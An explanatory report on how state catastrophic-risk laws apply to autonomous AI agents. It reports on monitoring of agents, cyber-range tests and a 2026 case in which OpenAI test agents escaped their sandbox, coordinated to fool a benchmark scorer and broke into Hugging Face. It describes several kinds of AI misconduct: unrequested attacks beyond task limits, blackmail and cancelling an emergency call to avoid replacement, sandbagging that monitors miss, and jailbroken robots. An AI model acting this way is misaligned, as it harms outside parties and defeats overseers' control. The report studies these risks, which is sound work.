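Large developers run too many agents for people to watch. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Other AI models read records of the agents' actions and flag the suspicious ones. People then look at a few of the flagged records.

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues estimated from the companies' own reports that people review less than 0.01 percent of internal agent activity at OpenAI and Anthropic. For OpenAI, the reports imply that between 1 and 10 of every 100,000 internal coding sessions reached a human reviewer. The calculation for Anthropic runs as follows:

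1. AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week.
2. That is one or two of every thousand, so the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.
3. People review about 50 of them, which is at most one in a million.

These figures count dedicated safety reviews and leave out the engineer who starts an agent and checks its work, so they don't mean that more than 99.99 percent of agent activity goes unsupervised. Pistillo and colleagues also quote Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, which suggests that people are involved in many of them. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. Apollo Research is also arguing for new disclosure rules, although it shows its arithmetic.

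When no engineer is watching an agent, the developer has to rely on its monitoring system. The clause requires *human* oversight, so an AI monitor doesn't count, however good it is. The developer could argue that the people responsible for the monitor oversee the whole system, much as customs officers oversee a port without opening most containers.

That argument works only if the monitor catches the problem and a person can act in time. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic said its reviews almost always happen within a week, by which time an attack may be long over. In a case OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident suddenly produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to finish.

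The reliability of the human reviewers is also unknown. Apollo Research has tested AI monitors at both companies by planting failures for them to find, but neither company has published a similar test of the people who come after the monitors. Until they do, a developer would be unwise to assume that its monitoring takes an unattended agent outside the clause. It should ask whether a person would learn of an attack in time to stop it.

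### The gap for attacks that humans direct

Suppose a gang uses a model to break into a power company and destroy $5 billion worth of equipment. If one member reads the model's findings and approves each stage, the attack falls outside the autonomous-conduct clause, however large the damage. If he instead gives the model a single instruction and leaves it to carry out the attack unsupervised, the clause applies, even though the model, its developer and the damage are the same.

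The main objection to the clause is that it leaves out most of what researchers call misuse, which Anterola and colleagues define as an AI system assisting a human actor in causing harm, such as a cyberattack. A developer doesn't have to treat the risk of such attacks as catastrophic or, if one happens, report it as a catastrophic risk that came true. GTG-1002 and the extortion campaign were attacks of this kind.

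The rest of the definition makes the omission harder to defend. The weapons scenario covers a model that gives a human "expert-level assistance", whether or not the human supervises it. The definition therefore covers a terrorist who consults a model at every step of making a pathogen, but not a hacker who gets the same help attacking a water system.

Defenders of the clause can reply that criminal law already applies to the human. The gang member has committed federal computer crimes and can go to prison for them. But hackers who work for a foreign government, as those behind GTG-1002 apparently did, are unlikely to be tried in an American court. Criminal liability also doesn't explain where the legislators drew the line, because the man who types one sentence and goes to bed has also committed a crime. And punishing an attacker afterwards doesn't give the developer a reason to look for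 the danger before releasing the model.

Another reply is that the clause exists for conduct that nobody directs. When an agent attacks without instructions, there may be no criminal to deter or arrest, and the developer may be the only one who could have prevented the harm. This is a good reason to have a special rule for autonomous conduct, but a weaker one for leaving out everything else. Legislators could have added a separate item for expert-level help with cyberattacks, as they did for weapons.

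The best defence is that the gap is narrower in risk assessments than it first appears. A developer assessing a model before release can't know which customers will supervise it. If the model can carry out a whole attack from one sentence, it is foreseeable that somebody will type that sentence and leave the model unsupervised, so the developer has to consider that capability anyway. The gap is widest for models that still need expert help, like the one in GTG-1002, and it should shrink as models improve. It remains for incident reports, because they depend on how closely the criminal was watching the model during the attack.

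Companies can also go further than the statute. Anthropic says that the framework it published under SB 53 covers "cyber offense" separately from AI sabotage and loss of control. The law requires the company to comply with its framework, although Anthropic could argue that this duty extends only to catastrophic risks as the law defines them. The autonomous-conduct clause covers only cyberattacks that a model perpetrates, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, appears to expect more. ITWeb reported that he told developers they must ensure their models do not "perpetrate or enable" cyberattacks.

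### Where the evasion clause begins

The evasion clause does not mention oversight, but it still doesn't cover what GTG-1002 did, because it requires the model itself to evade control. GTG-1002 evaded Anthropic's controls by tricking Claude into doing things it had been trained to refuse, and Claude did what its users told it to do. The clause doesn't cover the theft of a model's weights for the same reason. The developer loses control, but the model hasn't evaded anything.

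"Evading" is also narrower than some definitions of loss of control. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes systems that people cannot reliably control or shut down, systems that resist or circumvent oversight, and systems that recursively improve themselves. A model that keeps running because its off switch is broken would fit the first part of that definition, but it would be odd to say that the model had evaded anyone.

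The example of the criminal on holiday shows that the autonomous-conduct clause can apply even when an agent has not evaded anyone's control. His agent steals $1.2 billion with nobody watching, but it follows his instruction, stays in the account he opened for it and would stop if he told it to. It has not evaded the developer's control either, if the developer kept its ordinary ability to suspend the account.

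Suppose a chemical company's agent runs a plant, and the engineers order it to shut down for maintenance. It ignores the order to meet a production target, then misreads a pressure sensor. The plant explodes, causing $2 billion in damage but no injuries. The agent has stolen nothing and threatened nobody, and it already had access to the controls, so under most definitions there was no cyberattack. Only the evasion clause covers this case, because the agent escaped its user's control and the explosion followed.

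Both the autonomous-conduct clause and the evasion clause would apply to an agent that learns its developer is about to shut it down, copies itself to a rented server and uses stolen passwords to take $1.5 billion from a bank. It evaded the developer, and no human oversaw the theft. If the developer's staff had watched the whole theft on a screen, they would have had the knowledge and time to act but no way to stop it, so their oversight would probably not be meaningful. If a court disagreed, only the evasion clause would apply.

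## What controlled tests show

The agent that steals $1.5 billion to avoid a shutdown is a made-up example. A real model would need the ability to carry out such a theft when given the tools and the goal, and the propensity to do it unasked.

The autonomous-conduct clause can apply to a model that has the ability to attack but no propensity to do so. The criminal on holiday gave his agent the goal in one sentence, so the agent didn't need any harmful tendencies of its own. An attack that no human wanted requires both ability and propensity. To measure ability, researchers tell a model to attack something and record how far it gets. To measure propensity, they give it a task with limits and a chance to overstep them, and count how often it does.

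### How a cyber range works

For years, testers relied mostly on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player exploits a flaw in a system to find a hidden piece of text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticised these challenges as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders who watch for intruders. Each challenge also tests one skill at a time, while a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines.

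A cyber range is a simulated network on which an AI agent can attempt an entire attack. Experts set up the computers, the services that run on them and usually the security flaws, so that an intruder has to solve a chain of problems in order. A password on the first machine might open the second, and a flaw in the second might expose a database. The data is fake, so a successful attack harms nobody.

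The testers give the agent a computer with hacking tools, a connection to the network and a goal, then leave it to work without help. They record how many steps it completes before it reaches the goal or uses up its allotted tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

### The 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" that simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to control of the entire network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The AI agent starts inside the network, so the test does not cover breaking in.

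Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have improved its score.

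AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model, which AISI tested soon afterward, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, though an earlier account, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, put the figure for GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10.

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. This test range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The older version failed because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

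Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent for a score of 3 out of 10, and about 26 to 88 percent for 6 out of 10. The two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be equally good at "The Last Ones", although the newer one's success on "Cooling Tower" suggests it improved.

AISI concluded from the first result that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company networks once it had access. The test range had no defenders and little of the security software that companies normally use, and an agent was not penalized for setting off an alarm.

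### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building a range called "Zero Energy", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

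"Zero Energy" has much better protection than "The Last Ones". For example, it encrypts or signs internal traffic and runs software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. Its builders didn't plant a route for the attacker, so an agent had to find one they didn't know about. The goal was to take control of the research network's Windows systems by obtaining an administrator's credentials.

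Two OpenAI models did so in every run they completed, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December. The table gives the counts for all three ranges. The "Zero Energy" counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
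| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a twelfth run failed for technical reasons) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The gap between these two models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be due to chance.

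The agents received only the goal. This setup is much closer to an attack with no human oversight than the GTG-1002 campaign of September 2025, in which human operators approved each main stage.

One of the many limitations AISI listed was an error in the range's router that let the models reach protected internal systems directly from their starting point, though without any passwords. The result therefore shows what the models could do as intruders already inside the network, and is weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

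The network also had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. AISI had turned off one of Windows's main security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent months' security updates. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

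### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also tracks progress with a larger set of short tasks, each of which involves finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. To estimate how long each task would take a human expert, it timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

AISI uses a model's results to calculate its cyber time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. Length here means the time a human would need for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep working or how much damage it could do.

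In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The difference adds up quickly:

- At eight months per doubling, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. A model with a horizon of 16 minutes would have a successor with one of 45 minutes.
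- At 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9. The successor's horizon would be about 94 minutes.

The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, so the trend doesn't depend on one unusual result. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using data from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but the test can't measure by how much. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five. To keep results comparable over the years, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon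 for them. It is therefore unclear whether the pace has increased again or these two models represent a one-off jump.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these models run on servers that the developer controls. If someone misuses one, the developer can notice and close the account. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run their own copy. Users can also strip out the safeguards.

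In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. In its tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The new estimate rests on two Chinese models:

- **GLM-5.2**, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier on the short tasks. On "The Last Ones" it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.
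- **DeepSeek V4-Pro** matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on the short tasks. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at the time.

The open models lag further behind on whole attacks, although AISI considers its few ranges weaker evidence than its many short tasks. They are also cheaper to run. A full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost roughly $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $1,000 could make about 840 attempts with the cheapest model, so even a low success rate would matter.

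If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI did not predict this, and warned that open models may not reproduce the sudden jump of April 2026. It later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found only that the model trailed the leading American closed models.

The risk assessment before release is especially important for a developer that publishes a model's weights, because after release the developer cannot detect or stop an attack by someone else's copy.

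### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI sets out its thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, where the highest level for cyber capability is "Critical". A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

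On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out this level for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the level (*Path to Astra*). No earlier OpenAI model had received the designation.

OpenAI first tested Astra on building attacks for publicly known flaws, and Astra got a perfect score. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

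OpenAI was judging its own model, but it had reasons to avoid the label, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. It also had a reason to welcome the label, because a reputation for powerful models benefits a company that sells AI.

Irregular, an outside security company, partly disagreed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws, but did not find that it could successfully attack fully hardened targets. Some of the disagreement may come from companies defining "hardened" differently. AISI's "Zero Energy" result, three months later, supports OpenAI's second condition, but only for an attacker already inside the network.

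The Critical level describes what a model can do, while catastrophic risk also depends on how likely the model is to do it and how much harm would follow. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI described severe harms as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the state laws well before OpenAI expected it to cause harm that severe. Calling a model Critical also makes it even harder for the developer to claim that an autonomous cyberattack was unforeseeable.

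### Attacks that nobody asked for

In December 2025, AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour (according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*), but its findings nine months later were very different.

AISI gave models a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet's responses. AISI counted how often a model carried out a supply-chain attack on software outside the exercise. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that the victims use.

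GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Nobody had asked for these attacks. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block Astra from hacking.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reported lower numbers from the same institute. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither account explains the difference between 12 percent and 29.2 percent, so the exact rate is uncertain. The clearer instructions prevented almost all of the attacks, but at that rate a company that ran the exercise 10,000 times could still expect about 40.

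Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. In some runs, it noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. An automatic message isn't human oversight, so a real attack of this kind could meet the lack-of-oversight condition in the autonomous-conduct clause even though the agent had asked for permission.

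OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company built an exercise to see whether a model would do something similar. It chose extremely hard hacking tasks and put the same kind of prize in a nearby system that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden system in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. The table compares this with other tests of the two models. OpenAI's figures for the forbidden system, the reviewer and warnings all come from runs at the highest reasoning setting.

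| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a supply-chain attack outside the exercise | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a nearby forbidden system | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |

Astra looks much safer than its predecessor in three rows and much more dangerous in the first. This may be partly because the first row depends on both a model's propensity to attack and its ability to succeed. A weaker model can try to attack and fail, which makes it seem better behaved than it is. The temptations also differed, since OpenAI's exercise contained two planted targets while AISI's gave the model a whole imitation internet to explore.

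OpenAI acknowledged that the absence of attacks in its exercise does not prove that Astra would respect every limit in the real world. A developer assessing catastrophic risk should probably give AISI's result more weight than OpenAI's, because a single test in which a model attacks outsiders shows that it sometimes will under those conditions.

OpenAI also estimated how Astra would behave in ordinary work by having it continue, in a simulation, 54,218 coding tasks that staff had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged 34 cases of seriously unwanted behaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. The rate is about 1 in 1,600, so a large developer running a million tasks would see more than 600 such cases, though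 nothing suggests that they would cause anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

### Extortion

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment on extortion, tested 16 models from several developers in a simulated workplace. Each model managed a company's email and learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't predict how often an AI agent doing ordinary office work would threaten someone.

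Some of this blackmail might not be extortion under the state laws. The models tried to stay in service and did not demand money. In New York, extortion is a way of taking property. Using a secret to force someone to cancel a shutdown would be coercion, a separate crime that is not on the list.

The percentages also come from models that their developers have since replaced, so they don't show how the models of late 2026 behave. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated offices with email, messaging and sales software, but the seven kinds of bad outcome it recorded, such as data leaks and unauthorised payments, did not include threats. The closest result to the blackmail scenario came from Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception before release. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging about one kind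 of dishonesty, but a model that rarely falsifies data could still threaten someone.

### Theft

Cryptocurrency makes theft easier to test than the other listed crimes, because researchers can copy a real financial system and count what an agent takes. Anthropic's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025) used 405 smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out under fixed rules. Thieves had robbed all 405 between 2020 and 2025, and the researchers set them up on simulated blockchains.

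In simulated attacks, ten models together stole $550.1 million from 207 of the contracts. Many of the original thefts were public knowledge, so the models' training data may have included accounts of them. The best three models stole up to $4.6 million from contracts that thieves first attacked after the models' training data ended.

The researchers then tested models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Two models found new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, in two of the contracts. One of those models cost $3,476 to run, so it barely made a profit.

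The researchers told these agents to steal, so the experiment measured their ability to steal and not their propensity to do so. It also predates the large improvement in cyber ability in 2026. Still, it is one of the few tests with a result in dollars. The $550.1 million total is more than half the statutory limit, but it comes from 207 separate thefts averaging less than $2.7 million each, a pattern that the single-incident rule leaves out.

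The nearest evidence on propensity comes from OpenAI's simulated offices. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each could be done safely. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 percent of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8 percent. When OpenAI gave the models its standard rules on asking the user before a purchase, the rates were 7.4 and 4.3 percent. Unauthorised transactions are often mistakes, such as buying something the user only wanted to compare, so the rate of theft must be lower, perhaps much lower.

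### Murder and assault

There is little evidence on violent crimes. Anthropic's 2025 experiments included one scenario with a possible death. An executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and an automatic system had called for help. The model could cancel the call, and a majority of the 16 models tested did so in at least some runs.

Anthropic admitted that this scenario was even more artificial than the blackmail scenario. The victim was the person threatening the model, and cancelling one message was enough to kill him. A human who did this could be guilty of murder, but the model only had to give one command in a story. The result is a reason to test newer models on similar choices, but it is very weak evidence that a deployed agent would kill anyone.

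In most experiments with machines that could physically hurt someone, a human gives the orders. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used adversarial prompts to bypass the safeguards of three robotic systems, including a robot dog and a simulated self-driving system. The systems then complied with requests for harmful tasks such as driving into pedestrians. This shows that a model can control a dangerous machine and that its refusals can fail, but not that it would attack someone unprompted, which is the more worrying case under the autonomous-conduct clause.

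The violence tests in OpenAI's system card measure how Astra responds to people who may want to hurt themselves or others. Those tests help prevent misuse, but the clause doesn't cover misuse with a human in charge.

None of these experiments comes close to the statutory threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. To hurt that many people, an agent would probably need to control something like a hospital's oxygen supply or a fleet of cars. Tests such as "Cooling Tower", in which an agent attacks industrial equipment, may therefore be more informative about mass violence than tests of whether a model would kill one man in an email exercise.

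### What the tests leave out

**Defenders** are the most obvious omission. "The Last Ones" has none, and "Zero Energy" runs automatic protection but has no security team to notice an intruder and cut the connection. A median run of 15.4 hours would give a competent team plenty of time to respond if it noticed the intrusion. Researchers have started to add defenders to tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), for instance, describes ranges in which an attacking agent faces defending agents. In Irregular's tests, Astra scored 52 percent on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, which suggests that the latest models haven't become much stealthier.

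**Safeguards** are often off during tests because testers want to measure what the model itself can do. The public version of Astra is harder to misuse. It refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI adds filters beyond the model's own refusals. Results without safeguards still matter for stolen or openly published weights and for a developer's own work. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from inside OpenAI during a test.

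**A model may realise that it is being tested.** In the 2025 blackmail experiments, this realisation seemed to make Claude Opus 4 behave better. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent when it stated that it was being tested. AISI worries that the same realisation could have made Astra behave worse, because Astra often considered whether its targets were simulated. If Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, the 29.2 percent figure would overstate the danger.

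A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. According to OpenAI's system card, models from other companies have called parts of their environment simulated before taking unauthorised actions in real security incidents. In one of AISI's cyber tests, agents went beyond their limits in 10 of 122 runs, and some of their actions reached real people and organisations.

**A model could hide what it can do.** OpenAI told Astra to deliberately give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of these errors, compared with nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI didn't find that it does this by itself. But developers need accurate test results to decide whether a risk is material. The low detection rate also adds to doubts about judging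 an agent's crime by its written reasoning.

The lack of defenders in these tests makes the models look more dangerous than they are, while small token budgets and hidden abilities make them look less dangerous. AISI regards its "Zero Energy" results as a minimum because better tools, larger budgets or human help could improve them. It has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some high scores may reflect shortcuts that wouldn't work outside a test.

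None of these tests measures whether an attack would cause $1 billion in damage. "The Last Ones" ends when the agent controls the network, and "Zero Energy" ends when it has an administrator's credentials. The cost of a real attack would depend on what the agent did next and to whom. The break-in at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit cost $1.5 billion, while the same degree of access to a small clinic might cause $1 million in damage. To judge catastrophic risk from a test result, a developer has to estimate which victims its model could reach, how much they could lose in one incident and how likely that is. Those estimates become more urgent when a model scores 12 out of 12 on a cyber range.

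## Intrusions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox and spent more than two days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this. OpenAI, Hugging Face, and a team from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research each published an account. The accounts match on most of the events but differ on several numbers and on what the agents were trying to get.

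### The test and the early warnings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use it to obtain a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI ran the models without the filters that normally block hacking.

The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software through an internal OpenAI package server that fetched files from outside. Many agents shared one login to this server.

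Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22 percent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR and Redwood account, reports that the benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be broken through the intended flaw. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scoring checked only the flag, so an agent could get credit for an impossible task by finding another route.

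An agent with an impossible task could give up or look for a way around the rules. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents had been misusing the package server for weeks. In May, during training, one that couldn't find a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it, and more agents began leaving notes. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team saw signs of it. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym made themselves administrators of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

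Heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server on 4 July. Staff then discovered the break-in, took the server offline and replaced it with a clean one. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet through the new server shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July.

### From a request for help to an attack

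OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders on the package server and that other agents could read the folder names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages this way.

The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and expected the scorer to check their logs and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags.

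The agents organised a search for ways to fool the scorer. One agent with an unusually large budget became a coordinator and sent out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents agreed to experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky steps, but didn't always follow them.

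On 9 July, agents took over a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. The next day, an agent found valid Hugging Face logins left exposed online. OpenAI counted 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two at the same point in their account.

Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal its passwords. That afternoon, another agent ran commands on a server. By then, hundreds of others had stopped their other work to join the attack. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours took part, although at least one concluded that the activity was malicious and did not join.

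In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's network. OpenAI's inventory of what they reached includes:

- 41 of the production workers that process datasets;
- passwords and keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and staff messaging;
- four private code repositories, which the agents downloaded;
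- private datasets, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account;
- a draft change to the company's source code, which nobody accepted.

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, which seemed to be connected to hacking benchmarks. It found no tampering with the public models, datasets or software that people download from it.

### When people noticed

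Hugging Face's automated monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company locked the agents out on 13 July. Three days later, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not know whose it was. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was attacking its research systems. Staff investigating the alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the breach there. OpenAI announced the link the next day.

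OpenAI therefore learned of the attack a week after it had ended and 12 days after its agents had reached the internet. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fairly describes the discovery of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had already found and stopped the attack on itself.

Chance may also have helped. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect an external process killed them but could not identify it.

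### Reconciling the numbers

Most of the figures in circulation don't conflict, because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of agents | All those OpenAI launched for the tests |
| About 1,200 agents | Those that used the main message board |
| About 700 agents | Those that took part in attacking Hugging Face |
| About 17,600 actions | Attack steps that Hugging Face recovered from logs |
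| More than 70,000 messages and files | Communication between agents on the main board |
| About 4.5 days | First to last recovered action, 9 to 13 July |
| About 2.4 days | First leak of a Hugging Face server's secrets to the last recovered action |

Hugging Face first reported "more than 17,000" events. The more exact count comes from its later technical timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which refers to "the agent" in the singular, probably because Hugging Face saw the activity through one outside base and could not tell how many agents were using it.

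The counts of agents and messages are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of it. They found errors in its work and expected that they had missed others.

### What the agents were after

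OpenAI initially said that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test solutions. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion but later replaced a statement about answer keys with a weaker one about apparent connections, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

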